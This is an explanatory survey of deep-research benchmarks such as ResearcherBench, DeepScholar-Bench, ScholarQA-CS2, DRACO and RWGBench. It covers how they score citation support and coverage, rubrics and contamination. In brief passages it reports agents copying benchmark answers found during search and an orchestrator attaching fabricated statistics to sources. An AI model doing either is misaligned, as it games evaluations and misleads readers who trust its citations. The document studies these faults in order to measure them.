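# Deep-research benchmarks: how they grade retrieval, citations, related-work writing and research ideas, and where their scores disagree

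## What the benchmarks ask systems to do and how a score is made

A deep-research system uses a large language model to answer a question by repeatedly searching the web or a library of papers, reading what it finds and writing a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity had all released one by April 2025, and academic groups have built open versions such as STORM and OpenScholar. Scientists use these systems to look up technical details or survey a literature, and some ask them for a second opinion on an idea. A benchmark is a set of tasks and a procedure for scoring the results. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) counts 17 benchmarks for scientific or research-oriented deep-research systems.

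A deep-research system differs from a chatbot that can search the web because it searches repeatedly. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, defines deep research as breaking a complex query into parts, searching repeatedly for sources, and combining the evidence into a structured, cited report. In DeepScholar-ref, a simple open pipeline that Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues built for *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a language model writes search queries, summarises the results and then writes new queries, for at most two rounds of two queries each. The pipeline then discards irrelevant documents, ranks the rest and writes the report from the best of them. Du, Xu and colleagues point out in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) that the inner workings of commercial systems are private, so outsiders can mainly grade the finished report.

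### Why there is no answer key

Many tests of language models ask for a short fact, so a program can compare the reply with a stored answer. That method fails on a long report, because two experts could write very different but good reports on the same question. One question in *ResearcherBench*, by Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), is whether engineers could redesign the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to handle video and audio as efficiently as it handles text. Having an expert write a model answer doesn't help much. In *AstaBench*, a suite of tests for AI research assistants, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) observe that a grader with such an answer still has no obvious rule for scoring a different one, and that grading requires deep knowledge of a subject that may change.

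Related-work sections partly avoid this problem because many good human examples already exist. A related-work section explains what a paper builds on, where it departs from earlier work, and what gap it fills. In *RWGBench*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this "scholarly positioning" and distinguish it from a survey, which tries to cover a whole topic fairly completely. The writer chooses which papers to cite, where each one belongs in the argument, and how to present it, for example as a foundation or a contrast. The sections in the RWGBench test set are short, averaging 687 words and about 25 citations.

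Patel and colleagues treat the human author's reference list as one reasonable set among many. A system that cites a different but equally suitable paper has made no mistake, but a crude comparison with the author's list would count the citation as an error.

### From report to number

ResearcherBench shows how a score comes about. The system under test receives a question and returns a report, and two separate gradings follow.

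One of the grades is for content. For each question, experts have written a rubric, which is a list of points that a good answer should make, each weighted from 1 to 3. A language model checks the report against one point at a time and outputs 1 if the report makes the point and 0 if it does not. If a rubric has points weighted 3, 2 and 1, and a report misses only the point weighted 2, the report scores 4 out of 6, or 0.67.

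The other grading covers citations. A language model extracts every factual claim from the report, along with the surrounding text and any source link. A program fetches the text of the linked page, and the model outputs "yes" or "no" on whether the page backs the claim. Citation support is the share of cited claims whose source backs them, and citation coverage is the share of all claims that have a citation.

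Other benchmarks follow the same outline but differ in what they count. Patel and colleagues score whole sentences, so a sentence with one unsupported clause can fail as a whole, while Xu and colleagues score each claim separately. In DeepResearch Bench, the model extracts only statements that come with a link, so claims without a citation are not counted. If several statements cite the same page for the same fact, only one counts.

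The benchmarks also differ in how they combine measures into a final score. ScholarQA-CS2, the AstaBench test of long answers, averages four measures. DeepScholar-Bench takes the geometric mean of seven, a kind of average that drops sharply when any one measure is close to zero. ResearcherBench and RWGBench report each measure separately, with no overall score.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another system's output by written instructions. Its prompt contains the task, the report and the criterion, and its output may be a yes or no, a mark on a scale, or a preference between two reports. Benchmarks use LLM judges because of the volume of grading. DRACO has 3,934 grading criteria, so grading seven systems five times each took roughly 138,000 verdicts. The experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports.

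The judges are ordinary commercial models. Xu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini for rubric points and GPT-4.1 for citations, while Bragg and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly for its price. RWGBench uses an LLM judge only for prose quality. A program matches its citation lists, and small specialised models estimate, for example, whether the abstract of a cited paper fits the sentence that cites it. Most benchmark makers check on a sample how well LLM judges agree with experts.

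### Three standards of comparison

Every grading step compares the report with something. Across these benchmarks that something is a human-written text, a rubric or the cited source itself.

The human-written text is the easiest reference to obtain because it already exists. DeepScholar-Bench uses the related-work section of a real paper. An LLM judge extracts the section's essential facts, called nuggets, and checks how many of them appear in the system's version. The judge also compares how well the two texts are organised, and the human reference list shows which papers the system should have found. This method depends on the human section being good. Patel and colleagues therefore chose papers that a conference had accepted, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't guarantee a good section, since reviewers rarely accept a paper because of its related work.

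Grading with a rubric makes the score depend on whoever wrote the rubric instead of on one person's text. For ResearcherBench, a language model first extracted insights from the original discussions and background literature. One AI researcher then drafted rubric points and weights, and another reviewed them. For DRACO, 26 specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, drafted the rubrics with a language model's help. They typically spent 45 to 60 minutes on a first draft, which a second expert then revised. The rubrics average 39 criteria per task. About a tenth of the criteria are negative, so a report loses marks for faults such as an unsupported claim, and it can lose up to 500 points for dangerous medical advice.

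A language model writes the rubrics of ScholarQA-CS2. Its predecessor, ScholarQA-CS, which *OpenScholar* (2024) introduced, had 100 questions with rubric points that experts wrote by hand. Bragg and colleagues worried that those points reflected the preferences of two annotators, so they had a language model collect points from the answers of ten systems, label each as critical or merely valuable, and merge duplicates. The resulting rubric is broad, but it cannot include a point that all ten systems missed.

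Some benchmarks have a judge check each claim against the page or paper that the report cites for it. ResearcherBench and DeepResearch Bench fetch the page, whereas ScholarQA-CS2 uses quotations that the system supplies with its citations. This check works on any topic and needs no expert to prepare it. It shows whether the source supports the claim, but not whether the claim is true, and a report can pass while leaving out everything important.

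DeepResearch Bench does not fit neatly into these categories. A judge model writes and weights the criteria for each task, then marks the report alongside a reference report. Google's Gemini Deep Research, not a person, wrote the reference in April 2025. Du and colleagues added it because judges that saw one report at a time tended to give everything high marks. The final score is the report's marks as a percentage of the two reports' combined marks, so a score of 50 means the report did as well as the reference. Gemini Deep Research is also among the systems under test, and the judge is a Gemini model. This does not necessarily distort the ranking, but it is a reason for caution when Gemini does well.

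### The main benchmarks

*ScholarEval* (Moussa, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of the same name that reviews research ideas, and grades it and its competitors on a dataset called ScholarIdeas. Each system receives an idea, set out as a problem, methods and planned experiments, and writes an assessment of it. The assessment should address soundness, meaning how well existing literature supports the proposed methods, and contribution, meaning how far the idea advances on earlier work along each of several dimensions.

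| Benchmark | Task | Items | Origin of items | Standard of comparison | Qualities graded | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearcherBench | Answer an open question about AI research | 65 questions | Lab discussions, interviews, forums | Expert rubric; cited source | Rubric coverage, citation support, citation coverage | Xu and colleagues, July 2025 |
| DeepScholar-Bench | Write a paper's related-work section from its abstract | 63 papers (June 2025 set); 200 (November 2025 set) | Recent arXiv papers | Human-written section; cited source | Organisation, nuggets, quality of the sources found, citation support and coverage | Patel and colleagues, 2025 |
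| ScholarIdeas | Review a research idea | 117 ideas with 1,076 rubric points | Papers and peer reviews from ICLR 2025 and eLife | Rubric drawn from peer reviews | Coverage of reviewers' points; also valid references, evidence, depth, usable advice | Moussa and colleagues, 2025 |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Answer a computer-science literature question | 100 test queries | Questions that users put to OpenScholar | Rubric pooled from systems' answers; cited source | Coverage, relevance, citation support and coverage | Bragg and colleagues, October 2025 |
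| RWGBench | Write a related-work section from title, abstract and introduction | 100 test papers | ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML papers, 2023–2025 | Human-written section; abstracts of cited papers | Choice, placement and framing of citations; prose | Xie and colleagues, 2026 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Write a report on a specialist task in one of 22 fields | 100 tasks, half Chinese, half English | Written by experts to match the topics of real queries | Judge-written criteria with a Gemini reference report; cited source | Comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following, readability, citation support, number of supported citations | Du and colleagues, June 2025 |
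| DRACO | Write a report on a task in one of ten domains | 100 tasks | Perplexity user queries, rewritten | Expert rubric | Accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation, citation quality | *DRACO*, 2026 |

The benchmarks have few items, and how those items were chosen affects what a score can mean. ScholarQA-CS2 is closest to what people actually type. Bragg and colleagues took 8,000 random queries from OpenScholar in February 2025, had a language model keep the 3,500 that were clear English requests about computer science, sampled 200 of those and picked 100 by hand. Du and colleagues also started with real queries, 96,147 of them, but used them only to learn which topics people ask about. Specialists with doctorates or long experience then wrote new tasks in the same topic proportions.

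DRACO falls between these approaches. It starts from 1,000 Perplexity queries, sampled from September and October 2025, in which the user had shown displeasure with the previous answer. A language model removed personal details and then made the tasks broader and more precise, so that a request about executive pay at Google might become a comparison of Google, Meta and Apple. The resulting tasks are harder and tidier than ordinary queries. Perplexity's own product is among the systems that DRACO ranks, which is an obvious conflict of interest. But the selection works against that product, because the queries come from its dissatisfied users and tasks on which it scored above 90% went back to the experts for revision.

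ResearcherBench has 65 questions: 12 on technical details, 20 that call for a literature review and 33 of "open consulting", where the user wants informed judgment about an unsettled matter. At least two computer scientists rated each of several hundred candidate questions, and the benchmark kept only those that averaged 4 out of 5 or higher. All the questions concern AI, so a high score is weak evidence that a system would be useful in another field, such as chemistry.

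ScholarIdeas covers neuroscience, biochemistry and ecology as well as AI. Few researchers publish an idea before carrying it out, so Moussa and colleagues reconstructed ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and eLife, a life-science journal, both of which publish their peer reviews. A language model removed the results from each paper, restated the research plan and turned the reviewers' comments on that plan into rubric points. Six subject experts then corrected or discarded the output. One rubric point, for a brain-imaging study of visual attention, is that the plan lacks a neutral condition to serve as a baseline, which is labelled a major weakness of soundness. Moussa and colleagues kept only papers whose reviewers broadly agreed, which makes the rubrics more trustworthy but excludes the contested ideas for which a second opinion might be most useful.

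Benchmarks also differ in how much searching they require. For RWGBench, Xie and colleagues built a closed library of 1.09 million papers, and in most of their tests a standard search tool gives the language model up to 50 candidates from it. RWGBench therefore tests how well systems choose and place citations more than how well they find them. In DeepScholar-Bench, systems search for papers themselves, though only within arXiv, the open repository where computer scientists post their papers. ResearcherBench mostly tested commercial products through their websites on default settings, as a customer would use them.

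### Why some benchmarks keep changing their questions

A fixed set of questions becomes less reliable as a test over time. A report that cites a better result from 2026 may lose points under a rubric written in early 2025. A public dataset can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then reproduce the reference answers without doing any research. Experts could write new questions every few months, but Patel and colleagues consider the expense prohibitive.

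Patel and colleagues instead propose a live benchmark, which regularly replaces its items. They planned to supply new papers every month. A program collects recent arXiv papers, keeps only the first version of each, checks that it has a related-work section and a usable bibliography, and extracts both, so nobody has to write questions or answers. The June 2025 set uses papers posted from April to June of that year because Meta had released Llama 4, the main open model in the test, on April 5. The November 2025 set extends the method from computer science to physics, biology, economics and finance. *LiveResearchBench* serves the same purpose with 100 expert-curated tasks that require current information.

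This protection weakens over time, because the training data of a 2026 model may well include a paper from June 2025, along with its human-written section. The June set is therefore a weaker test of new models than of the models it first tested. Replacing the items also makes scores harder to compare, because systems tested in different months are given different papers. The safest comparison is between systems tested on the same set.

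Using recent papers also doesn't prevent a system from finding answers while it searches. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of this problem. A search may return links that reveal the benchmark's name or a question's number. It may return context from the question that narrows the search. In the worst case, it returns a page with both the question and the answer, which the system can simply copy. Related-work tasks are especially exposed because the human-written section is in a public paper. Patel and colleagues discard search results published after the paper in question, and Moussa and colleagues also use each source paper's date as a search cutoff.

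Bragg and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to a changing literature and fix the set of papers that systems can search. The search tools they provide for ScholarQA-CS2 return only papers from before May 1, 2025, whenever the test takes place. A system tested in 2027 could therefore search the same papers as one tested in 2025, which makes the comparison fair in that respect. The date limit does not correct for any advantage the newer model gains if its training data included the 100 questions.

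## Whether citations support the claims, and how many claims have them

Benchmarks separately measure citation coverage, which is whether claims have citations, and citation support, which is whether the cited sources back the claims. Stricter versions of coverage count a claim only if its citation also supports it. A report with one well-supported citation and forty uncited claims has perfect support but almost no coverage. Under the looser definition, a report has full coverage if every sentence has a link, even if none of the linked sources support its claims.

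Both measures are older than deep-research systems. In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang studied generative search engines, which answer a query in a few sentences with links. They had human annotators check the answers and reported the results using two terms borrowed from information retrieval. Citation recall was the share of statements that their citations fully supported, and citation precision was the share of citations that supported the statement beside them. Later that year Tianyu Gao and colleagues automated the check in a benchmark called ALCE, replacing the annotators with a language model trained to recognise entailment, where one text, if true, makes another true. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, still treat that procedure as the standard way to measure citation recall.

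The terminology has since become inconsistent. Xu and colleagues call citation support "faithfulness" and coverage "groundedness". Du and colleagues call support "citation accuracy", and Patel and colleagues call coverage "claim coverage". In RWGBench, Xie and colleagues use "citation precision" and "citation recall" for the overlap between a system's reference list and the human authors' list, rather than for support or coverage.

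### From a report to two ratios

For ResearcherBench, Xu and colleagues split each report at its paragraph breaks, which keeps every request to GPT-4.1 short. They instruct the model to extract the claims from each piece and leave out opinions, speculation and descriptions of method. To find a claim's web address, the model matches the citation marker directly after the claim to the report's reference list. If no marker directly follows the claim, the model leaves the address empty.

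A program next groups the claims by address, so that it needs to fetch each page only once, and downloads the text with Jina Reader, a service that converts web pages to plain text. If a claim is unclear on its own, GPT-4.1 consults the surrounding passage before it gives a verdict. The verdicts lead to two ratios:

faithfulness = cited claims that the source supports ÷ all cited claims

groundedness = cited claims ÷ all claims

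Suppose a report makes 10 claims and cites sources for 6, and those sources support 5 of the 6. Faithfulness is 5/6, or 0.83, and groundedness is 6/10, or 0.60. Multiplying the two gives 5/10, or 0.50, the share of all claims that a reader could confirm by following a link. Xu and colleagues don't report this product, though it is arguably the number readers care about most.

Groundedness gives the sixth citation full credit even though it supports nothing. Attaching an irrelevant link to each of the four uncited claims would raise groundedness to 1.00 but lower faithfulness to 0.50. Deleting the bad citation instead would raise faithfulness to 1.00 but lower groundedness to 0.50. The share of claims with a supporting source would stay at 0.50 in both cases, so it is harder to inflate than either ratio.

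Xu and colleagues' instructions to the models depart from the formulas in ways that affect the scores. The judge answers "yes" if the page contains the claim "entirely or partially", which raises faithfulness. It can also answer "unknown" when a claim is too vague to check or a page fails to load, and the program drops those claims from the calculation. This is sensible for a page behind a paywall, but a page that never existed also fails to load, so an invented reference may not lower the score. The rule about markers can lower scores, because a writer who makes three claims from one source and cites it once at the end of the passage may get credit for only the last claim.

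Xu and colleagues collected the reports in March and April 2025, with these results:

| System | Faithfulness | Groundedness | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Gemini Deep Research (2.5 Pro) | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Grok 3 DeeperSearch | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
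| GPT-4o Search Preview | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

The last column multiplies the published averages, which only approximates the share of all claims with a supporting source, because the product of averages can differ from the average of the products. With 65 questions, the differences among 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86 are too small to rank the systems. The differences in groundedness are much larger. Roughly five in six of OpenAI's cited claims pass the check, but the extractor could not match about two-thirds of OpenAI's claims to any citation.

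Sonar Reasoning Pro, a language model with a search tool, has the highest groundedness in the table but the lowest faithfulness. When the two scores are multiplied, it ranks below both Gemini and Perplexity's own Deep Research.

Xu and colleagues think the general pattern of high faithfulness and low groundedness shows that systems rely heavily on the model's own knowledge or reasoning. That is plausible, since half the questions ask for judgment on unsettled matters, where a useful remark may have no single source. But the marker rule must account for some of the gap, and nobody has measured how much. Xu and colleagues also told the two models with search tools to cite academic sources in a numbered style, but ran the deep-research products on their default settings. The instruction may have helped Sonar reach 0.68, although GPT-4o Search Preview received it too and reached only 0.39.

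### How much of a sentence the source must back

In a long report, many sentences make more than one claim, and a cited source often supports only part of the sentence. Benchmarks grade these sentences differently.

DeepScholar-Bench (Patel et al.) grades citations leniently and sentences more strictly. A citation counts as precise if its source supports at least one claim in the sentence, and citation precision is the average over all citations in the report. A sentence counts as covered only if its sources together support every claim in it, but these can include sources cited one sentence before or after. The abstract of the paper whose related-work section the system is writing also counts as a source, since the system received it as its task. A sentence about what that paper does can therefore pass without any citation.

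Hwang and colleagues describe a similar split in ScholarQA-CS2, but with the claim as the unit. Citation precision requires only partial support, while citation recall requires the citations to fully support the claim. Recall is therefore a strict form of citation coverage. A claim with a useless citation scores zero, whereas ResearcherBench would count it as grounded.

ScholarQA-CS2 and DeepScholar-Bench also average precision differently. The ScholarQA-CS2 program averages it within each claim and then across claims. Suppose one claim has four citations, only one of them good, and another claim has a single good citation. The claims score 0.25 and 1.00, for an average of 0.63. If each claim were its own sentence, the DeepScholar-Bench method would pool the five citations and give 2/5, or 0.40. Attaching many weak citations to a single claim therefore lowers the score less in ScholarQA-CS2.

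DeepResearch Bench (Du et al.) checks citations with a procedure called FACT, short for "Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness". FACT pairs each linked statement with its web address, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether the page gives sufficient evidence for the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs that pass, and "effective citations" is the average number of passing pairs per task. FACT skips statements without a link, so it doesn't measure coverage, the share of statements that have citations. Effective citations shows how much checkable material a report contains, but a system can raise that number by writing more, even if its coverage stays the same.

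DeepTRACE, a framework for auditing AI search and deep-research products, arranges the same kind of information in two matrices, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the citation matrix, a 1 means that the statement cites the source. In the support matrix, a 1 means that the source backs the statement, whether or not the report cites it there. Citation accuracy is the number of cells with a 1 in both matrices, divided by the number of 1s in the citation matrix. Citation thoroughness divides the same number by the 1s in the support matrix, which gives the share of possible supporting links that the report made. Thoroughness can reveal when a system has found the right source but cited it beside the wrong statement, an error that most other methods treat as a plain lack of support. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports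 that DeepTRACE found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%, depending on the system.

A single sentence is enough to separate these definitions. Suppose a report states that sparse attention reduces memory use and improves accuracy on long documents, with one citation at the end. The source measured memory use and did not test accuracy. The scores depend on whether the extractor keeps the sentence whole or splits it into two claims:

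| Benchmark | Sentence kept whole | Sentence split into two claims |
|---|---|---|
| ResearcherBench | Faithfulness 1/1, groundedness 1/1 | 1/2 and 2/2 if both claims get the citation; 0/1 and 1/2 if only the second does |
| DeepScholar-Bench | Citation precision 1, claim coverage 0 | The same, because the rules combine the claims again by sentence |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Citation precision 1, citation recall 0 | Citation precision 0.5, citation recall 0.5 |
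| DeepResearch Bench (FACT) | Probably 0/1, with no effective citation | 1/2, with one effective citation |
| RWGBench | Probably 0.5 | Does not apply, because the test uses whole sentences |

ResearcherBench has the widest range, from a perfect score if partial support is accepted to a faithfulness of zero under the marker rule. That rule counts the claim about memory as uncited because no citation directly follows it, so the only cited claim is the unsupported one about accuracy. An extractor that splits sentences inconsistently would make scores fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the report.

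DeepScholar-Bench gives the most informative result for this sentence. The precision of 1 means the source belongs there, and the coverage of 0 means a reader cannot confirm the whole sentence from it. If the next sentence cited a study of accuracy, the coverage would become 1. It is not entirely clear how the judge applies these rules, because DeepScholar-Bench publishes a single prompt for both measures, which asks whether the references support "all aspects of the claim". The lenient rule for citations therefore works only if the program splits the sentence into claims before the judge sees it.

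### What the judge gets to read

A verdict of "not supported" can mean that the source lacks the evidence or that the judge wasn't given the relevant passage. ResearcherBench and FACT try to avoid the second problem by fetching the whole page, but paywalls can block this, and the page may have changed since the system read it. Hirsch and colleagues take the source text from the system's own log, so the judge gets the same text the system did. They also use the log to discard any URL the system never retrieved. This isn't possible with most commercial products, which don't publish their logs.

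ScholarQA-CS2 judges citations by the excerpts that systems supply with them. If a system supplies only a title, the citation can earn at most half credit. Hwang and colleagues note that the two plain language models in the test often return only titles, and that copyright can also prevent a deep-research system from obtaining a paper's text. Half credit is a rough compromise. Full credit would be too generous, because a title can show that a paper is about the right subject but seldom that it found a particular result. But a correct citation to a paywalled paper loses half its credit through no fault of the writer.

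In RWGBench, Xie and colleagues give a small language-inference model each cited paper's abstract and the sentence that cites it. The model predicts whether the abstract entails the sentence (scored 1), contradicts it (0) or does neither (0.5). The report's claim-support score is the average over its citations. The sentence about sparse attention would probably score 0.5, because an abstract that mentions only memory neither entails nor contradicts the whole sentence.

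Neutral verdicts earn half credit, so a section in which every citation was neutral would score 0.5. If no abstract contradicts its sentence, a score of *s* means that 2*s* − 1 is the share of citations that earned full credit. The human-written sections scored 0.866, so 73% of their citations would have earned full credit. With a search tool that matches papers by meaning, the 16 combinations of model and method scored between 0.472 and 0.689. For the best of them, the share would be about 38%, so the gap between system and human would be wider than the gap in raw scores.

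That best result came from GPT-5.5 with an ALCE-style prompt stressing that the text must rest on the supplied abstracts. With an ordinary prompt and the same search tool, the model's claim-support score was 0.528, which is 0.16 lower. The ALCE-style prompt also made the model cite fewer papers, about 0.78 per sentence instead of 0.99. The difference in claim-support scores suggests that they partly measure how a tester phrases the request.

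When Patel and colleagues scored the human-written sections in DeepScholar-Bench, they gave the judge only the title and abstract of each source, so it marked citations as unsupported when the evidence was elsewhere in the paper. For the systems, they could give the judge the snippets that the language model had read, but no such record exists for human authors. Patel and colleagues concluded that the automatic scores for the human-written sections were too low, so they checked a small sample by hand and instead published estimates of 0.90 for citation precision and 0.85 for claim coverage.

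Some systems score higher than the human estimates, but this is poor evidence that they cite better than people. The human figures come from a hand check of a few examples, while the systems' figures come from an automatic judge that reads the same snippets the system wrote from. A system could also pass this test and still misrepresent a paper if the snippet left out a qualification that appears later in the text.

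### Citation density and the DeepScholar-Bench scores

Patel and colleagues obtained the scores below on the June 2025 set. A "search agent" is a language model that can call a search tool over several rounds, and DeepScholar-ref is their own pipeline. The Claude model was Opus 4 and the Gemini model was 2.5 Pro. The last two columns are averages per report.

| System | Citation precision | Claim coverage | Sentences | Inline citations |
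|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written sections (estimate) | 0.900 | 0.850 | 28 | 27 |
| DeepResearcher (Llama 4) | 0.312 | 0.396 | 35 | 7 |
| STORM (Llama 4) | 0.238 | 0.586 | 31 | 21 |
| OpenScholar (Llama 4) | 0.010 | 0.138 | 26 | 19 |
| Search agent (Llama 4) | 0.316 | 0.368 | 16 | 5 |
| Search agent (GPT-4.1) | 0.498 | 0.470 | 16 | 61 |
| Search agent (o3) | 0.425 | 0.495 | 24 | 16 |
| Search agent (Claude) | 0.701 | 0.760 | 27 | 8 |
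| Search agent (Gemini) | 0.415 | 0.398 | 19 | 8 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch (o3) | 0.399 | 0.138 | 74 | 6 |
| DeepScholar-ref (Llama 4) | 0.674 | 0.851 | 53 | 35 |
| DeepScholar-ref (GPT-4.1) | 0.788 | 0.899 | 115 | 89 |
| DeepScholar-ref (GPT-4.1, o3) | 0.824 | 0.760 | 70 | 42 |
| DeepScholar-ref (GPT-4.1, Claude) | 0.944 | 0.895 | 72 | 40 |
| DeepScholar-ref (GPT-4.1, Gemini) | 0.904 | 0.937 | 86 | 63 |

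OpenAI's coverage is low largely because its reports contain few citations. Its average report has 74 sentences and 6 inline citations, while human authors cite about once per sentence. A citation can cover its own sentence and one on either side, so even well-chosen citations would reach at most 18 sentences, or about 24% of the report. Only the abstract could cover the rest.

Having many citations doesn't guarantee high coverage. The GPT-4.1 search agent put 61 citations into 16 sentences, nearly four each, but covered less than half of its sentences. The Claude agent reached a coverage of 0.760 with 8 citations in 27 sentences. If each citation counted only for the sentence it appears in, those 8 citations could cover at most 8 sentences, so most of the agent's coverage must come from citations in neighbouring sentences or from the abstract.

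The allowance for neighbouring sentences therefore matters, and Patel and colleagues tested it by computing claim coverage with windows from zero (the same sentence only) up to five sentences on either side. Coverage rose for every system as the window grew, because a wider window can only add sources. They argue for stopping at one sentence because readers must work harder to find the right source when it is five sentences away. A window of one also fits ordinary academic prose, in which an author may introduce a paper with a citation and describe it further in the next sentence.

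Coverage can be much higher than precision. STORM, for example, scored 0.586 on coverage and 0.238 on precision. Bad citations lower precision, but they don't lower coverage if another nearby source or the abstract supports the sentence.

The search tool also affects these scores, although neither measures search directly. Patel and colleagues ran DeepScholar-ref with GPT-4.1 and Claude on three search services, keeping the language models and instructions the same. Citation precision was 0.944 and claim coverage 0.895 with arXiv's own search, 0.846 and 0.781 with Parallel, and 0.711 and 0.578 with Tavily. A weak citation score may therefore partly reflect the material that the search returned. The wording of the task also affects the scores. When Patel and colleagues replaced the abstract with a two-sentence summary of the paper's main idea, the systems' new citation precision scores had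 a correlation of only 0.59 with the original ones, compared with 0.84 for claim coverage.

Patel and colleagues find the same broad pattern on the November 2025 set of 200 papers from several sciences, with versions using o3 beating versions using Llama 4. But the scores themselves changed considerably. DeepScholar-ref with GPT-4.1 and o3 fell from 0.824 to 0.563 on citation precision, while the o3 search agent rose slightly, from 0.425 to 0.475, so DeepScholar-ref's lead shrank from 40 points to 9. Its strong citation scores in June may therefore depend a good deal on the 63 computer-science papers used then.

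The FACT scores from DeepResearch Bench (Du et al., June 2025) show a similar tension between accuracy and quantity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search had the highest citation accuracy, 94.0%, but only 9.8 effective citations per task. Gemini Deep Research had 111.2 effective citations per task at 81.4% accuracy. OpenAI Deep Research had 40.8 at 78.0%, Perplexity Deep Research had 31.3 at 90.2%, and Grok Deeper Search had 8.2 at 83.6%.

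Dividing effective citations by accuracy gives a rough count of all the cited statements in a report. For Gemini, this is about 137, of which about 25 fail the check. For Grok, it is about 10, of which fewer than 2 fail. Someone surveying a subject may prefer 111 supported statements and accept the errors, while someone who will copy statements into a paper without checking them is probably safer with fewer citations and higher accuracy.

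### Where citation errors enter a system

A score for the finished report does not show how a bad citation got there. Rasheed and colleagues blame search tools, which often rank papers by how similar their text is to a query. A paper that refutes a treatment uses many of the same words as one that supports it, so the system may cite whichever one came up. This is a reasonable explanation of how an unsuitable paper gets retrieved, but it doesn't explain why a language model that has the paper's text misses what the paper found.

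As a remedy, Rasheed and colleagues propose that systems record the path from each source through each step of reasoning to each claim. A benchmark could then measure "provenance coverage", the share of claims with a complete path, and "provenance soundness", the share of citations whose source entails the claim above a chosen threshold. Provenance coverage is stricter than groundedness because a link at the end of a sentence is not a complete path. They also propose measuring how long an expert takes to verify a claim. Their paper is a proposal with a small constructed example, so it provides no evidence on how existing systems would score.

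In August 2026 Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through TrajectoryKit, Nvidia's AI-Q and ModelScope's MS-Agent, the top three open-source entries on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026. Each system consists of several agents, which are language models with separate jobs. Searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from what the searchers return, and an orchestrator assembles the final report.

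The method compares an agent's output with the input that agent received, instead of with the original web page. For each sentence, an LLM judge looks for supporting passages in the input. If the input supports the sentence only partly or not at all, the sentence is a hallucination. If the support depends on passages that had no citation, the agent relied on uncited input. If the passages had citations, the error is an uncited output when the agent dropped all of them and insufficient citations when it kept too few. The sentence about sparse attention would be a hallucination if nothing in the input mentioned accuracy. If a second source in the input showed better accuracy and the agent did not cite it, the same sentence would have insufficient citations.

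To trace an error in the final report, Hirsch and colleagues start with the orchestrator. If its sentence agrees with its input, they follow the supporting passages back to the agent that wrote them and repeat the test. On 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, the results were as follows:

| System | Citation recall | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Hallucinations among the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
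| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Low citation recall reflects different problems in different systems, and a single score does not distinguish them. Most of the errors in MS-Agent's reports are bookkeeping errors, and some of its citations point to the system's internal notes instead of a source. The claims with broken citations are often true but need a better reference. TrajectoryKit's errors are more serious because its orchestrator repeatedly attached exact but fabricated statistics to sources that do not contain them.

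Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the strength of the language model explains much of this difference. TrajectoryKit uses one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, for every job, while the other two systems reserve a stronger model for the orchestrator. The researchers didn't run the same system with different models, so this explanation is untested.

The agents' own error rates are quite different from the figures in the table. In AI-Q, 70.8% of the researcher's sampled sentences contained an error, against 30.9% of the orchestrator's. Many of the researcher's errors never reach the report, because the orchestrator doesn't use every note. The tracing rule also works backwards from the report and stops at the first agent that failed, so if both agents mishandled the same fact, it counts the error only against the orchestrator.

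Agents that condensed one document at a time did best. The snippets that AI-Q's searcher took from single pages had an error rate of 3.8%, compared with 62.0% for its summaries of all the results for a query. Citations seem to stop supporting claims when agents combine sources, which is a problem because combining sources is the main purpose of a deep-research system.

These figures depend on an LLM judge. Hirsch and colleagues had people label 50 sentences from AI-Q, and the automatic labels matched the human labels in 76% of cases. That agreement is high enough to compare agents whose error rates differ by 40 points or more, but too low to read much into small differences between error types.

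Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on all 50 English tasks. One replaced the researcher's notes with the original snippets. The other added a single instruction to the orchestrator's prompt, telling it not to use uncited information. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the snippets and to 69.6% with the instruction. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the snippets and to 91.0% with the instruction, and the DeepResearch Bench score for report quality barely changed. The standard errors on recall are between 3 and 4 points, so a gain of 5 points is encouraging but could be partly due to chance. With the instruction, the orchestrator's share of the errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0% and the researcher's rose from 14.8% to 23.0%.

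## Whether the references exist and the claims are true

A report may cite a work that does not exist, or one that exists but does not support the claim. Even when the work supports the claim, the claim may be false.

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro et al., 2026) describes a deep-research report that cited a real source for a claim the source does not support. The report stated that 75% of American participants in the PILLAR trial preferred an injection to a daily pill for preventing HIV, and it cited a drug company's press release. The press release covers other groups of patients and does not mention the trial, which had not finished. Other studies had found similar preferences, so a reader who knew the field might easily have accepted the claim.

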